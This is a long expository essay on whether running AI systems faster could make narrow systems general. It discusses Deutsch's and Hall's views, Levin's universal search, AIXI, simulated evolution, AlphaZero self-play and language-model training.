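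Deutsch even guessed that an ape's brain could run a human mind if someone made the intricate changes to its neurons needed to transfer the program. An ape has much less memory than a person, but people don't use all of theirs at once. He thought the experiment would be highly immoral because it would create a person inside deficient hardware. In this view, an ape mainly lacks a program, which is close to what Finney said about the poodles.

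Deutsch writes that every improvement in chess programs since Alan Turing's first design in 1948 has come from confining the program's attention more tightly to the moves likely to win. An AGI would instead need to be able to choose to lose, play the most interesting move rather than the best one, or invent another game. In his view, giving narrow programs more and more predetermined functions will not produce this ability, which he expects to arrive in a jump. If he is right, a faster chess engine is no closer to AGI than a slow one, and the work that makes chess engines better leads away from AGI.

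The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, pressed Deutsch on whether people really all have the same range. Patel cited a literacy survey in which between 21% and 24% of Americans could not do basic tasks such as finding the expiry date on a driving licence, and asked whether they could have come up with the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch said yes, except for people with brain defects, but added that wanting to learn is not enough. He said the person's existing ideas have to be ready for the new ones, and someone from a very different culture might have to learn much of a civilisation first.

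This concession implies that, even on Deutsch's view, a mind above the threshold may make no progress however fast it runs. Two people with equally fast brains and equal memories may be at very different distances from an idea, and a faster brain helps only the one who is working towards it. Deutsch's account of prehistory is an extreme example. He holds that early people could already think creatively, but their cultures suppressed every new idea, so almost nothing changed for hundreds of thousands of years. Running such a society a thousand times as fast would have produced the same stasis in less time.

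Patel also raised the case of a cat that opens a door by climbing on a counter and jumping onto the handle, although it has never seen another cat do this. This looks like a guess followed by a test. If cats have a limited kind of creativity, human creativity may have limits too. Deutsch answered that an inherited program for jumping onto branches could produce the same behaviour, and he contrasted it with telling a story, which no animal does. His explanation is possible, but he can easily maintain a sharp threshold if he counts everything below it as instinct, and it isn't clear what an animal would have to do for him to call it creative.

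### Chimpanzees and scientists

Hall set the threshold at what he called a universal learning system, one that can keep improving itself without limit. This requires more than human-level intelligence, because people might build a machine only as intelligent as themselves, and that machine might build another no better than itself.

Hall tried to separate this question from speed but found it difficult. He estimated that a human-level AI on hardware a thousand times as fast could read a book in one second, take a college course in ten minutes, and produce a lifetime's intellectual work in a couple of weeks. It would be hard to deny that such a machine was more powerful than a person, but it might still have the same limit on what it could learn.

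Hall first considered animals as evidence against universality. Chimpanzees learn a good deal, but they would never create even a chimp-level AI, however long they worked on it, because the concepts they can form are clearly limited. People might have a higher limit. Children learn fast and in set phases, then settle into a fairly fixed understanding of the world, and people do not show runaway self-improvement. Computer programs had not shown it either. Douglas Lenat's AM and Eurisko, which Hall thought came closest to the kind of learning researchers wanted, seemed to work well at first and then stopped making progress.

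As Hall noted, these failures come mainly from brains and programs that would be below the threshold, if there is one, so they cannot show what happens above it.

On the other side, Hall thought that humans have fared so differently from their nearest relatives that only a difference in kind could explain it. People have almost the same genes as chimpanzees, yet people have spread over the whole planet while only about 100,000 chimpanzees survive. Neanderthals had brains about 10% larger than ours, but by his account their technology stayed essentially constant for 100,000 years. His conclusion doesn't follow, because small advantages can compound. A species that was only slightly better at passing on what it learned would keep more of each generation's discoveries, and after enough generations the results might look like a difference in kind.

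Hall's favourite argument was based on the scientific community. A single scientist has a limited memory, grows old and gets stuck in one way of seeing things, but science as a whole seems to have no limit on what it can learn. It has even replaced inborn ideas, such as the idea that the ground stays still. If engineers can build one machine with human-level intelligence, they can build a community of them, and that community would be universal.

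Even a universal community may learn slowly. In the comments under *Superintelligence 5*, one reader claimed that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists rose by about as much. Others attributed the decline to easy discoveries running out. A researcher on graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick, recalled that the first experiments involved little more than attaching wires to a sheet of it. A few years later, a publishable experiment required stacking several perfect layers and then destroying the surface underneath. This suggests that a thousand times as much thinking may produce much less than a thousand times as much insight, though it doesn't prove that there is a ceiling.

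Hall suspected that the average person falls just short of universality on their own. A research scientist needs an IQ of about 140, he wrote, and roughly 1% of people become scientists or engineers. A sped-up AI with an IQ of 100 might then get a lot of work done, while one with an IQ of 140 or 200 might improve itself exponentially. Finney had argued similarly on the mailing list that an average person would never arrive at general relativity or quantum mechanics, no matter how long they thought. He proposed testing this by giving ordinary people unlimited time to solve hard puzzles from Mensa, the high-IQ society.

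The figure of 140 is only weakly supported. Hall acknowledged that IQ tests do not measure the ability to innovate, and a link between scores and careers is weak evidence of what someone could do in a thousand years. Deutsch would put almost everyone above the threshold, so he and Hall could expect quite different results from speeding up the same person.

Hall had another reason to doubt that one fast mind would be enough. Innovation often depends on mavericks such as Alfred Wegener, who proposed continental drift against the orthodoxy of his field, and a single mind might become so set in its ways that no amount of time would free it. He concluded that a takeoff would need a community of AIs at the level of research scientists. *Superintelligence 5* argues instead that one fast system could match a group by trying different approaches at different times. That would work only if the system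 can give up an approach that has stopped being useful.

### Finite memory and built-in preferences

In 2025 the AI pioneer Yann LeCun dismissed the idea of general intelligence. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, defended it and accused LeCun of confusing it with universal intelligence, The Decoder reported. Hassabis accepted that any practical system must specialise to some degree, but argued that a general system can in theory learn anything computable if it has enough time, memory and data. He counted both the human brain and large AI models as approximate Turing machines.

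*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* answers that even if brains are approximately universal computers, their finite memory, time and attention let them handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. It adds that people feel their intelligence is general because they cannot see the problems they are unable to handle.

The objection about memory is mathematically sound. A machine with M bits of memory can be in at most 2^M different states. If it receives no new input and makes no random choices, it must return to an earlier state within 2^M steps and then repeat itself forever, like Vinge's tape loop. But 1,000 bits already allow about 10³⁰¹ steps before it has to repeat, more than any real computer could run. In practice, memory becomes a limit much earlier, when a problem requires holding more at once than there is room for. Paper and disks help with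 that, as Deutsch says, but they do so by adding memory rather than speed.

Hall also discussed a limit on learning that comes from inductive bias, a learner's built-in preference for some patterns over others. After the numbers 2, 4, 8, a learner that prefers doubling will predict 16, and one that prefers gaps growing by two will predict 14. Both patterns fit the data, so the prediction depends only on the learner's bias. A strong bias makes learning fast where it fits the world and hopeless where it doesn't. A learner with a weak bias can learn more kinds of things but may be too slow to be useful. Some conclude that every usable learner must be limited in what it can learn.

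Hall replied that a scientific community can try many biases until one fits. The trade-off also means speed can help produce generality, since a faster computer makes it practical to use a learner with a weaker bias. But someone has to replace the old learner, because a chess engine run on the faster computer keeps all the preferences its programmers gave it.

### What today's broad systems imply

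Sharp thresholds were easier to believe in when every program was plainly narrow. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) treat machine intelligence as a continuum that runs through human-level AGI to systems more capable than large organisations. Their examples of recent AI work include generating hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, many with computer-checkable proofs. AI has also ported a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and found nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system.

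Some earlier predictions look poor given this list. Hall expected the first human-level AIs to be secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers. Deutsch wrote that developers would have to stop defining a testable objective and training a program to meet it. Language models learned largely by predicting the next word, which is such an objective, yet they became far broader than he seems to have thought possible without a jump.

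Deutsch could reasonably reply that proofs, working programs and security flaws can be checked against a fixed standard, whereas he was talking about new explanations, for which he thinks no such standard exists. Being a universal computer in principle doesn't settle the matter either. Hassabis had called AI models approximate Turing machines, but in January 2026 he said that the systems of the time were "nowhere near" human-level AGI (Fortune, 2026).

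Gradual improvement can still produce something that looks like a threshold. Suppose a system makes a mistake in 1% of its steps and never notices. It will complete a 100-step argument without error about 37% of the time, and a 1,000-step argument about once in 23,000 attempts. Extra time for longer arguments barely helps it. Now suppose it catches and repairs 99 of every 100 mistakes. It will complete the 1,000 steps correctly about 90% of the time, so extra time is now useful, even though the system only got gradually better at noticing errors. The vote among the poodles has the same effect.

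If the threshold works this way, it may differ between subjects. A model that can run its code or submit its proofs to a checker will find most of its mistakes in programming and mathematics, so speed will help it there first. It may gain much less from thinking about a historical question for a thousand years, because no similar check would reveal a mistake it made in the first week.

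## Searching all programs: what unlimited speed could do and what it costs

Bostrom's poodles could do the work of a genius only if someone gave them the right program to follow. Universal search, which the mathematician Leonid Levin described in 1973, removes the need for that person. It runs every possible program, a little at a time, until one of them produces an answer that passes a check. With enough speed, it would solve any problem that some program can solve, as long as there is a way to check the answer. This is the strongest argument that speed alone could produce general intelligence.

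### How the search works

The method needs a computer that can run any program, and a verifier, which is a procedure that can tell whether a proposed answer is right. If the problem is to find the factors of a large number, the verifier multiplies the proposed factors and compares the result. The search then goes in rounds:

1. In round k, take every program up to k bits long.
2. Run each program of L bits for 2^(k−L) steps. In round 10, a 3-bit program gets 128 steps and a 10-bit program gets one.
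3. Give whatever a program outputs to the verifier, and stop if the verifier accepts it.
4. If nothing passes, start round k + 1, in which every program runs for twice as long.

The rounds keep the search from getting stuck. Some programs never finish, and no general method can tell which ones, so a search that ran each program to its end before starting the next would eventually reach one and never move on. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (Achille and Soatto, 2025) shows that choosing programs at random and running each to its end doesn't help, because the search takes infinitely long on average, even if someone first removes all the programs that never finish.

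Suppose that some program of L bits solves the problem in T steps, including the time for the check. It receives about one part in 2^L of all the computing, so it has had its T steps by the time the whole search has used about 2^L × T. Apart from a constant factor for overheads, this gives the bound

search time ≤ 2^L × T

The bound holds for the fastest solver, and the search requires no prior information about that solver. The factor 2^L stays the same however large the problem becomes. Nobody knows the fastest way to factor large numbers, but universal search takes at most a constant multiple of that method's running time, for numbers of any length.

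The argument that speed is enough then goes as follows:

1. For every task that an AGI should be able to do, some program does it.
2. A verifier can recognise when the task has been done correctly.
3. Universal search therefore finds a solution within 2^L × T steps, and a fast enough computer could perform that many in a second.
4. A system that can do all these tasks is general.

The first premise follows if whatever a brain does is computation, which Bostrom and Deutsch both assumed. The other three are less secure.

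### What each extra bit costs

For a solver that is 100 bits long, or about 12 characters of text, and needs only one step, the bound is 2^100, or about 1.3 × 10^30 steps. A computer that performs 10^18 steps a second, about the speed of a leading supercomputer, would take some 40,000 years. A thousandfold speedup would cut this to 40 years, but making the solver ten bits shorter would do the same, since 2^10 is 1,024.

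| Length of the solver | Time at 10^18 steps a second | Time at a thousand times that speed |
|---|---|---|
| 60 bits | 1.2 seconds | about a millisecond |
| 80 bits | 14 days | 20 minutes |
| 100 bits | 40,000 years | 40 years |
| 120 bits | 42 billion years | 42 million years |

Each doubling of speed lets the search reach programs one bit longer. The programs run independently, so many processors can share the work, but a million computers would reach programs only 20 bits longer than one computer would. A computer a billion times as fast as the one in the example, running since the Big Bang, would by now have reached programs 148 bits long. Nobody knows how short a program for AGI could be. If the shortest were 1,000 characters (8,000 bits) long, the factor would be about 10^2408.

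In 2002 Hutter described a way to avoid multiplying by this factor. His algorithm looks for proofs that a program solves the problem correctly within a certain time, and it switches to the fastest such program it has found. For any well-defined problem, it takes at most about five times as long as the fastest program that has such a proof, plus an amount of time that doesn't grow with the size of the problem. But that added time includes the search for the proof, which grows exponentially with the proof's length. The algorithm would eventually save time for someone with an endless supply of ever larger problems of one kind, but for a single problem of ordinary size it is as impractical as Levin's.

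### P versus NP and the Exponential Time Hypothesis

A cleverer method might find the right program without trying nearly all the others. Whether one exists is closely related to the question of P versus NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class of problems whose solutions it can check in polynomial time. Finding a program of L bits that produces an accepted answer within T steps belongs to NP, because anyone can check a candidate by running it. If P equalled NP, the time needed for this search would grow only as some power of L and T, without the factor 2^L. The question was still open in December 2026, according to Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* Even a positive answer might be useless in practice, because a polynomial can be as large as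 (10n)^1000, an example given in an essay in Communications of the ACM.

In October 2026, AI models did overturn a related belief. 3-SAT is the problem of finding values for n true-or-false variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three of the variables. Trying every combination takes 2^n attempts. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, says that every method needs exponential time, at least 2^(εn) steps for some fixed ε above zero. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), who write a blog on computational complexity, reported OpenAI's proof that the hypothesis is false. Anthropic published its own refutation hours later. One of its internal models had found the core algorithm without human input, according to Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi*, a Turkish news report.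 Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the new running time as 2^O(n log log n/√log n). The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, which is enough to refute the hypothesis. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues still consider it plausible that no method can reduce the exponent to a smaller power of n, such as n^0.99.

The saving is far too small to be useful. For a million variables, log log n/√log n is about 0.97 with logarithms to base 2, so the new formula would save almost nothing even if its hidden constant were 1. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, estimated that Anthropic's bound beats the best earlier methods only from about 2^(2.2 × 10^12) variables. Majdoddin's improvements lower this to 2^(8.6 × 10^9), a number with about 2.6 billion digits. Both companies' papers make clear that nobody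 is meant to run the algorithms. Universal search would gain nothing from them anyway. Strassle (2026), in *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time*, extended the result to every computation that relies on lucky guesses, but the time is still nearly exponential in the number of steps. Universal search takes time exponential only in the length of the program, which is usually much smaller than the number of steps the program runs for.

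### Tasks without a verifier

Some important tasks come with a verifier. Achille and Soatto mention proving a theorem with a proof checker and writing code that has to pass a given set of tests. It is harder to verify that an answer is the best one than that it is a good one. In March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a route of 855,597 units through 24,978 places in Sweden, and anyone with the map data could check its length. According to Eurasia Review, researchers needed another fourteen months, and a computation equivalent to about 85 years on one machine, to establish that no shorter route exists. A verifier that only measures routes could have confirmed that Helsgaun's was within a given length limit, but not that it was the shortest.

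Much of what people do at work has no verifier of even this limited kind. For example, nobody has written a procedure for determining whether legal advice is sound. A lawyer could serve as the verifier, but at one minute per answer she would need almost two years without a break to judge a million answers, and the search may produce far more. A faster computer would produce the answers sooner, but she would take just as long to judge them. The same is true of a proposed drug if the only reliable check is a trial with patients.

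A different problem arises when the verifier accepts some incorrect programs, because a search that tries every program may find one of those first. Suppose someone wants a program that sorts lists and tests each candidate on twenty lists. A program that just stores the twenty sorted lists would pass, and universal search will return that program if it comes up before a real sorting program.

Someone might use the search only once, to find an AGI program, and let that program do everything else. The verifier would then have to be a test of general intelligence. A test of 200 yes-or-no questions would be too short, because a table of the answers takes up little more than 200 bits and the search would almost certainly find it before an AGI program. To make the table longer than the shortest AGI program, the test needs more questions than that program has bits. Writing 10,000 questions may be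 feasible, but searching for a program of nearly 10,000 bits is not, and the search could still find narrow programs that fit the test's style of question first.

Schmidhuber (2003), in *The New AI*, describes an extreme example of a search that doesn't pick out the answers. A very short program runs all programs in turn, the first on every second step, the next on every second of the remaining steps, and so on. If our universe is the result of a computation, as he assumes, this program computes it and everyone in it. In that sense, anyone could write a program today that would eventually contain every possible general intelligence. Finney's worry about evolved programs applies here, since whoever ran it would have no way to find the intelligent parts.

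### AIXI and its bounded version

Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI does not need a verifier for each task. It needs only a reward, a number that it receives from its environment after each action. To choose an action, it does the following:

1. It considers every program that could be producing what it observes.
2. It discards the programs that conflict with what it has seen so far.
3. It gives each remaining program of L bits the weight 2^−L, so that simple explanations count for more.
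4. It picks the action with the highest total future reward on average, using those weights.

The prediction part goes back to Ray Solomonoff. Schmidhuber explains that if the data come from any computable probability distribution, the predictor's probabilities converge to the true ones, and its total expected error stays finite however long the data go on. If the environment is fully deterministic, the predictor soon stops making mistakes.

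The results about action are weaker, because an agent can make mistakes that it cannot undo. If one of two identical doors leads to a permanent trap, the agent cannot work out which one, however much computing it does. Hutter proved that an agent of this type eventually does as well as one that knew its environment from the start, but only for collections of environments in which some single agent can achieve this. AIXI's weights also depend on the programming language, since a program that is short in one language may be long in another. In 2015 Hutter and Jan Leike showed that, with an unfortunate choice of language, AIXI can assign such a high probability to disaster following any departure from its routine that it never tries anything else.

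No computer of finite speed can run AIXI exactly, because it would have to consider infinitely many programs, including some that never finish. Hutter therefore defined a bounded version, AIXItl, which considers only agents of at most l bits that use at most t steps per action. It first searches for proofs that a given agent never overestimates its own future reward. Before each action, it runs all the agents that have such a proof and follows the one with the highest estimate. Hutter proved that, by this measure, AIXItl does at least as well as any agent within these limits that has such a proof. AIXItl needs about 2^l × t steps per action, which for l = 100 and t = 1 would take the same 40,000 years as before.

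AIXI shows that a general agent does not need a separate verifier for each task, which weakens the objection to the second premise. But someone still has to provide the reward, and a reward for running a law office well is about as hard to write down as a test for good legal advice.

### Is a universal searcher general?

Unlike a chess engine, universal search can output anything, so more speed lets it do new kinds of tasks. On today's machines it is close to useless, because a year at 10^18 steps a second covers only programs up to about 84 bits long. At a vastly higher speed, the same code could prove theorems, design circuits and break ciphers.

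Levin's method covers all programs from the start, and speed only determines how far down the list it gets. The method is therefore not an example of a narrow system that became general.

Whether the searcher would count as intelligent depends on the definition. By Legg and Hutter's, a fast enough searcher would do very well if it had a verifier or reward for each environment. Other features make it seem less intelligent. In its basic form the method remembers nothing, so even after solving a thousand problems it starts the next one from the one-bit program. It also needs a person to turn each problem into a verifier, which may be most of the work of solving it. Achille and Soatto would measure intelligence by success per unit of time or computing, and by that standard universal search would rank at about the bottom of the methods that work.

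### How learning buys speed

The factor 2^L depends on the solver's length, which depends on what the system already has. If many solutions use the same 60-bit routine, the system can store the routine under a 10-bit name. Every solver that uses the routine once becomes 50 bits shorter, which makes the search for that solver about 10^15 times as fast. Achille and Soatto compare this to mathematicians naming a theorem once they notice they keep repeating the same steps.

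Schmidhuber describes a system that does this. It searches through programs and stores the ones that worked, so it can reuse them as parts of later programs. He first gave it simpler tasks from a small formal language, and it then found a program that solves the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle of moving disks between pegs, for any number of disks. A tower of n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, but the program that generates the moves can be short. The puzzle is very different from the work of a law office, but the result shows that a search can become faster by storing and reusing what it found.

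Achille and Soatto turned the idea into a theorem. Let h be the steps that solve a new task and D the data that the system trained on. Then the greatest speedup that training can give satisfies

log₂(speedup) = I(h : D)

where I(h : D) is the algorithmic information that the data and the solution share. It measures how many bits shorter the description of the solution becomes for someone who already has the data. If a solution takes 100 bits to describe from scratch but only 60 bits given the data, they share 40 bits, and training can speed up the search by 2^40, or about a trillion. In the example above, this reduces 40,000 years to 1.2 seconds. A computer a thousand times as fast would reduce them to 40 years.

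The proof is short, as Achille and Soatto acknowledge, and depends mostly on how they define time. A system that guesses part of the answer correctly will finish early, but it rarely guesses correctly, so they divide the number of steps by the probability of taking that path. For example, a machine that has to find a secret string of n bits might guess the first k bits and try all possibilities for the rest. If the guess is right, it needs only 2^(n−k) steps, but the guess is right only once in 2^k attempts, so the time is still 2^n. By this measure, randomness doesn't speed up the search, but information does. The theorem gives only the best case, because a real system may fail to extract the information in the data.

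A hint can supply the same information. Ten bits of relevant advice, only a few words in a prompt, can make the search about a thousand times as fast. A complete plan removes the search, leaving only the time to carry it out.

A second theorem caps the logarithm of the speedup from training at K(q), the length of the shortest program that describes the process q that generates the tasks and data. If the world that generates them is simple, the system soon learns everything about it, and more data bring no further speedup. Large gains require a world with many reusable facts. Achille and Soatto think human text comes from such a world, because the information that one stretch of text gives about the next seems to keep growing as the stretches get longer. This growth has been observed empirically, but they assume rather than prove that it continues.

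Achille and Soatto's most surprising result is that a system with unlimited computing time doesn't need to learn anything. Suppose an untrained system needs 2^100 steps for a task but has time for only 2^60. It must learn at least 40 bits from its data. Each doubling of the available time reduces this minimum by one bit, so with time for 2^100 steps the minimum is zero. They call a system with that much time a "savant", because it gets every answer right by brute force and acquires nothing it could use on another task. In chess, one of their examples, a search through all possible continuations would eventually find the best move without any training, so training is useful only because time is limited.

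The theorem shows what is possible in principle, but no actual system has the resources to be a pure savant. Developers also train many reasoning models to reach answers in fewer steps, which pushes them away from being savants. But the result reverses the usual question of whether speed could produce general intelligence, because a system with unlimited speed could solve every checkable problem and would have no need to learn. A system with limited speed can solve hard problems only if it has learned enough to make the search short, and one more bit of relevant knowledge helps as much as doubling the computer's speed.

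## Running evolution, self-play or training faster

Animals get the knowledge that shortens a search from evolution and experience, game programs get it from practice, and language models get it from text. These processes change the system, so the argument that a faster copy has the same abilities doesn't apply to them. Stockfish remains a chess engine at any speed, but one line of small wormlike animals evolved into people over more than half a billion years. If someone could run such a process fast enough, it might turn a narrow system into a general one within a few months.

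### Repeating evolution on a computer

Evolution has no intelligence, yet it produced ours. In 1976 the roboticist Hans Moravec concluded from this that engineers could do the same, just as birds and insects had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible. Chalmers has made a similar argument. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguish two versions of it. One takes evolution's success only as a sign that the problem is not too hard for engineers, whatever method they use. The version that depends on speed has three premises:

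1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced it, doing so was not extremely hard for evolution.
3. Before long, computers will be fast enough to repeat, on a human timescale, all the selection that our ancestors went through.

It follows that simulated evolution will be able to produce human-level intelligence. The simulation would be a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly scores each program in a population with a fitness function and copies the best ones with random changes.

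Evolution can take far less computation than trying every program, because it keeps what worked and changes it slightly. Shulman and Bostrom cite a very rough estimate that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have lived on Earth, which is far too few to have tried more than a tiny fraction of the possible genomes. Unless our ancestors were extraordinarily lucky, there must have been a path from worms to people along which small improvements helped creatures survive and reproduce.

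To find out how fast the computer would have to be, Shulman and Bostrom counted neurons:

- About 10^19 insects are alive at any time. With 100,000 neurons each, like a fruit fly, they have 10^24 neurons between them, and other animals might raise the total to 10^25.
- A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations per second of simulated time, and an electrically realistic one takes 1.2 million. More detailed models could cost another 10,000 times as much, while models of whole groups of neurons could cost a thousand times less than the simple one.
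- Nervous systems are less than a billion years old. To fit a billion years into one, the simulation has to run a billion times as fast as life did.

They put the requirement at between 10^31 and 10^44 operations a second for a year. The lower figure looks too low, since their own inputs multiply to about 10^34. The fastest supercomputer of 2012 ran at 10^16, and they thought that even a century of progress at the usual rate would not close the gap. At 10^18 operations a second, the computation would take ten trillion years even by their lowest estimate.

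A human engineer could avoid much of this work. Evolution was not a search for intelligence and often selected against it, because bigger brains use more energy and take longer to mature. A great deal of selection was driven by contests between immune systems and parasites, and mutations that have always been lethal keep recurring. The third premise depends almost entirely on how much avoiding such waste would reduce the work. Shulman and Bostrom thought the reduction could be many orders of magnitude, but they could not say whether it was 5, 10 or 25.

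These figures also leave out the computation needed to simulate an environment. Animals need things to see, eat and run away from. These already existed in nature, but a simulation has to compute them. Simulating the physical world exactly would take far too much computation. Shulman and Bostrom doubted that this would be necessary, since an artificial world designed to reward abstract reasoning might work better than a copy of nature. This is plausible, but a population that evolves in a world of chess problems may only become good at chess, and nobody knows how simple a world could be and still produce general intelligence.

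### The evolution anchor

The researcher Ajeya Cotra used a similar calculation in her 2020 report on when transformative AI might arrive. She took 10^25 operations a second for all the nervous systems alive at one time and multiplied it by 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. The result, 10^41 operations, became known as the evolution anchor. It was one of several biological comparisons in the report, and Cotra treated it as an upper bound on the computation needed to develop AGI. She expected better algorithms to lower it to about 10^36 by 2100.

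Critics objected that Cotra had counted the computing needed to simulate neurons but not their environment. One reply was that the creatures might play fairly simple games for a very long time, and if the games took as much computing as the brains, the total would only double. Ahuja and Schmidt reviewed the criticisms in their 2023 paper *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* and made an alternative estimate based on thermodynamics.

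The anchor turned out to have little influence on the forecast. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from 2026, the highest and lowest anchors cancelled out, and the comparison with a single human brain gave nearly the same forecast by itself. (The retrospective puts the evolution anchor at 10^45, which doesn't match Cotra's multiplication.)

Language models gained broad abilities with far less computation. GPT-3 took about 10^23 operations to train in 2020. According to the retrospective, the computing power available for training has since grown about 3.6-fold a year, which would put the largest training runs of 2026 above 10^26 operations. That is more than 14 orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor. But these models learned from human-written text, so they started with the results of evolution and did not have to repeat it.

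### Observers always find that evolution succeeded

The second premise has a different weakness, which more speed would not fix. Suppose that intelligence evolves on only one in 10^1000 planets with life. All observers would still find that it had evolved on their own planet, because the other planets would have no observers. Shulman and Bostrom call this an observation selection effect. A perfect simulation of evolution on one Earth-like planet would then almost certainly end without intelligence, and the programmer would have to simulate an absurd number of planets to produce it.

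Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. In an example Shulman and Bostrom use, God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. A woman who knows this finds that she is in one of the first ten rooms.

Under the self-sampling assumption, she should reason as if she were a random pick from everyone who exists. She was certain to be in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but had only a one in 100 chance if it landed tails, so once she learns her room number, the probability of heads is 100/101. Under the self-indication assumption, her existence is also evidence for the outcome with more people. This makes tails 100 times as likely as heads before she learns her room number, and the two equally likely afterwards.

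The self-indication assumption strongly supports the second premise. If intelligence evolves easily, far more planets have observers like us, so our existence favours easy evolution by a factor as large as 10^1000. Shulman and Bostrom note that this could outweigh almost any evidence from biology, which some people will take as a reason to reject the assumption.

Under the self-sampling assumption, the fact that humans evolved is no evidence about whether intelligence is hard to evolve. Abilities that evolved more than once are better evidence, because the selection effect only guarantees that they evolved in the observers' own line of descent. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and had an extremely primitive nervous system, yet octopuses developed memory, visual communication and tool use. Crows, whose ancestors split from ours about 300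 million years ago, also make tools. Without any training, a crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

These cases make it unlikely that learning and tool use were the hard part of evolving intelligence, at least for an animal that already has neurons. But nervous systems evolved only once, and as far as anyone knows, human-level intelligence did too. An octopus may also have a kind of intelligence that doesn't extend any further, much as a chess program's methods don't extend to other work. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that the evidence rules out many, but not all, of the ways intelligence could be hard to evolve. Biology therefore gives some support to the argument for simulating evolution, but a faster computer would not guarantee success.

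### AlphaZero's millions of games

Self-play is a much cheaper process that also changes the system. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, described AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. It started with random moves and went through these steps:

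1. A neural network looks at a position and gives each possible move a probability, p, and the expected result of the game, v.
2. The program uses these numbers to explore 800 continuations, which gives it better move probabilities, π, and then it picks a move.
3. At the end of the game, the rules determine the actual result, z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
4. Training adjusts the network to reduce the following quantity, along with a penalty that keeps its internal settings small:

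(z − v)² − Σ π log p

The first term shrinks as the network predicts results more accurately. The second shrinks as its immediate judgement of each move gets closer to what the exploration found. The next games therefore start from better judgements, which the exploration then improves further.

| Game | Training time | Games played | Time per move | Time to overtake an earlier program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
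| Chess | 9 hours | 44 million | 40 ms | 4 hours (Stockfish) |
| Shogi | 12 hours | 24 million | 80 ms | under 2 hours (Elmo) |
| Go | 34 hours | 21 million | 200 ms | 8 hours (AlphaGo Lee) |

In chess this comes to more than 1,300 games a second. Someone who played one game an hour without sleeping would need about 5,000 years to play as many games as the program played in training. A game of 100 moves at 40 milliseconds each lasts four seconds, so most of the speed came from playing games side by side on 5,000 chips. In a match of 100 games with one minute per move, the trained program beat Stockfish 28 times and drew the other 72.

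Unlike a pure speedup, this gave the program new abilities, but all of them were within one game. Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy for each game. The chess network takes in an eight-by-eight board and gives probabilities for 4,672 possible moves, none of which places a stone on a Go board. Another 44 million games might have improved its chess, but they could not have added a Go move to that set.

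*Learning to Play* (2026) describes AlphaZero as the first program to show that a program can be both general and strong. This is true of the training method, which hardly changed from game to game. But for each game, people gave the program the exact rules and a suitable way to represent the board and moves, and it then learned from scratch. Chollet's distinction applies here because the method can produce several skill programs, each of them narrow.

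### Why games run fast and the world does not

A computer can play millions of games of chess because the rules are short, complete and take little computation to apply. AlphaZero was programmed with the exact rules, so it could compute the exact position after any move. A simulated game of chess is also a real one, so whatever the program learns from it applies to chess played anywhere.

A simulated patient can only approximate a real one, because nobody knows all the rules that determine how a body responds to a new drug, and applying the known rules in full detail would take an enormous amount of computing. A system that practises on it will learn the simulation's errors too. The faster the system practises, the sooner it reaches the point where it can learn more only from a real trial.

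A faster processor would not speed up practice in the real world, just as a sped-up doctor still has to wait for the blood test. Shulman and Bostrom considered giving simulated creatures robot bodies to avoid having to simulate their surroundings. They rejected the idea partly because robots living in real time might take millions of years to repeat the important steps of evolution.

Many robots can work side by side, as AlphaZero's chips did. If a robot needs an hour to attempt a task, 5,000 of them could make about 44 million attempts in a year. Working in parallel helps when attempts are short and independent, but if a drug's side effects take five years to appear, a trial needs five years to detect them, however many patients it enrolls.

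Mathematics and programming resemble games in that a computer can check the results in seconds. How far speed could take AI therefore depends a good deal on whether practice in these subjects also improves other abilities.

### Broad ability from predicting the next word

Language models are probably the best evidence that more computing can make a system broad even when its objective is narrow. In the main phase of training, the model reads part of a text and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Training then adjusts it to reduce the average of

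−log₂ p(the token that actually came next)

This term is 1 if the model gave the right token a probability of one half, and about 10 if the probability was one in a thousand.

Predicting text is as narrow as chess in that it is a single task with a single score, but the text can be about anything. A model needs some arithmetic to predict what follows "7 × 8 =", and knowing some law helps it predict the end of a contract. Developers don't have to write a separate objective for each skill, because all of these skills improve the same score. As developers put more computing into training with this objective, the models got better at many tasks they hadn't been individually trained for.

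One of the rival explanations for the breadth is greater computing power. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* attributes the improvement since 2020 largely to giant data centres and finds that progress has followed the amount of computing fairly predictably. By the same account, however, algorithms also became about three times as efficient each year. Combined with 3.6-fold annual growth in computing, this raised effective computing almost 11-fold a year, and better methods accounted for nearly half of that rise on a logarithmic scale. The 3.6-fold figure itself combines higher spending, cheaper computing and longer training runs, so it does not measure faster chips alone.

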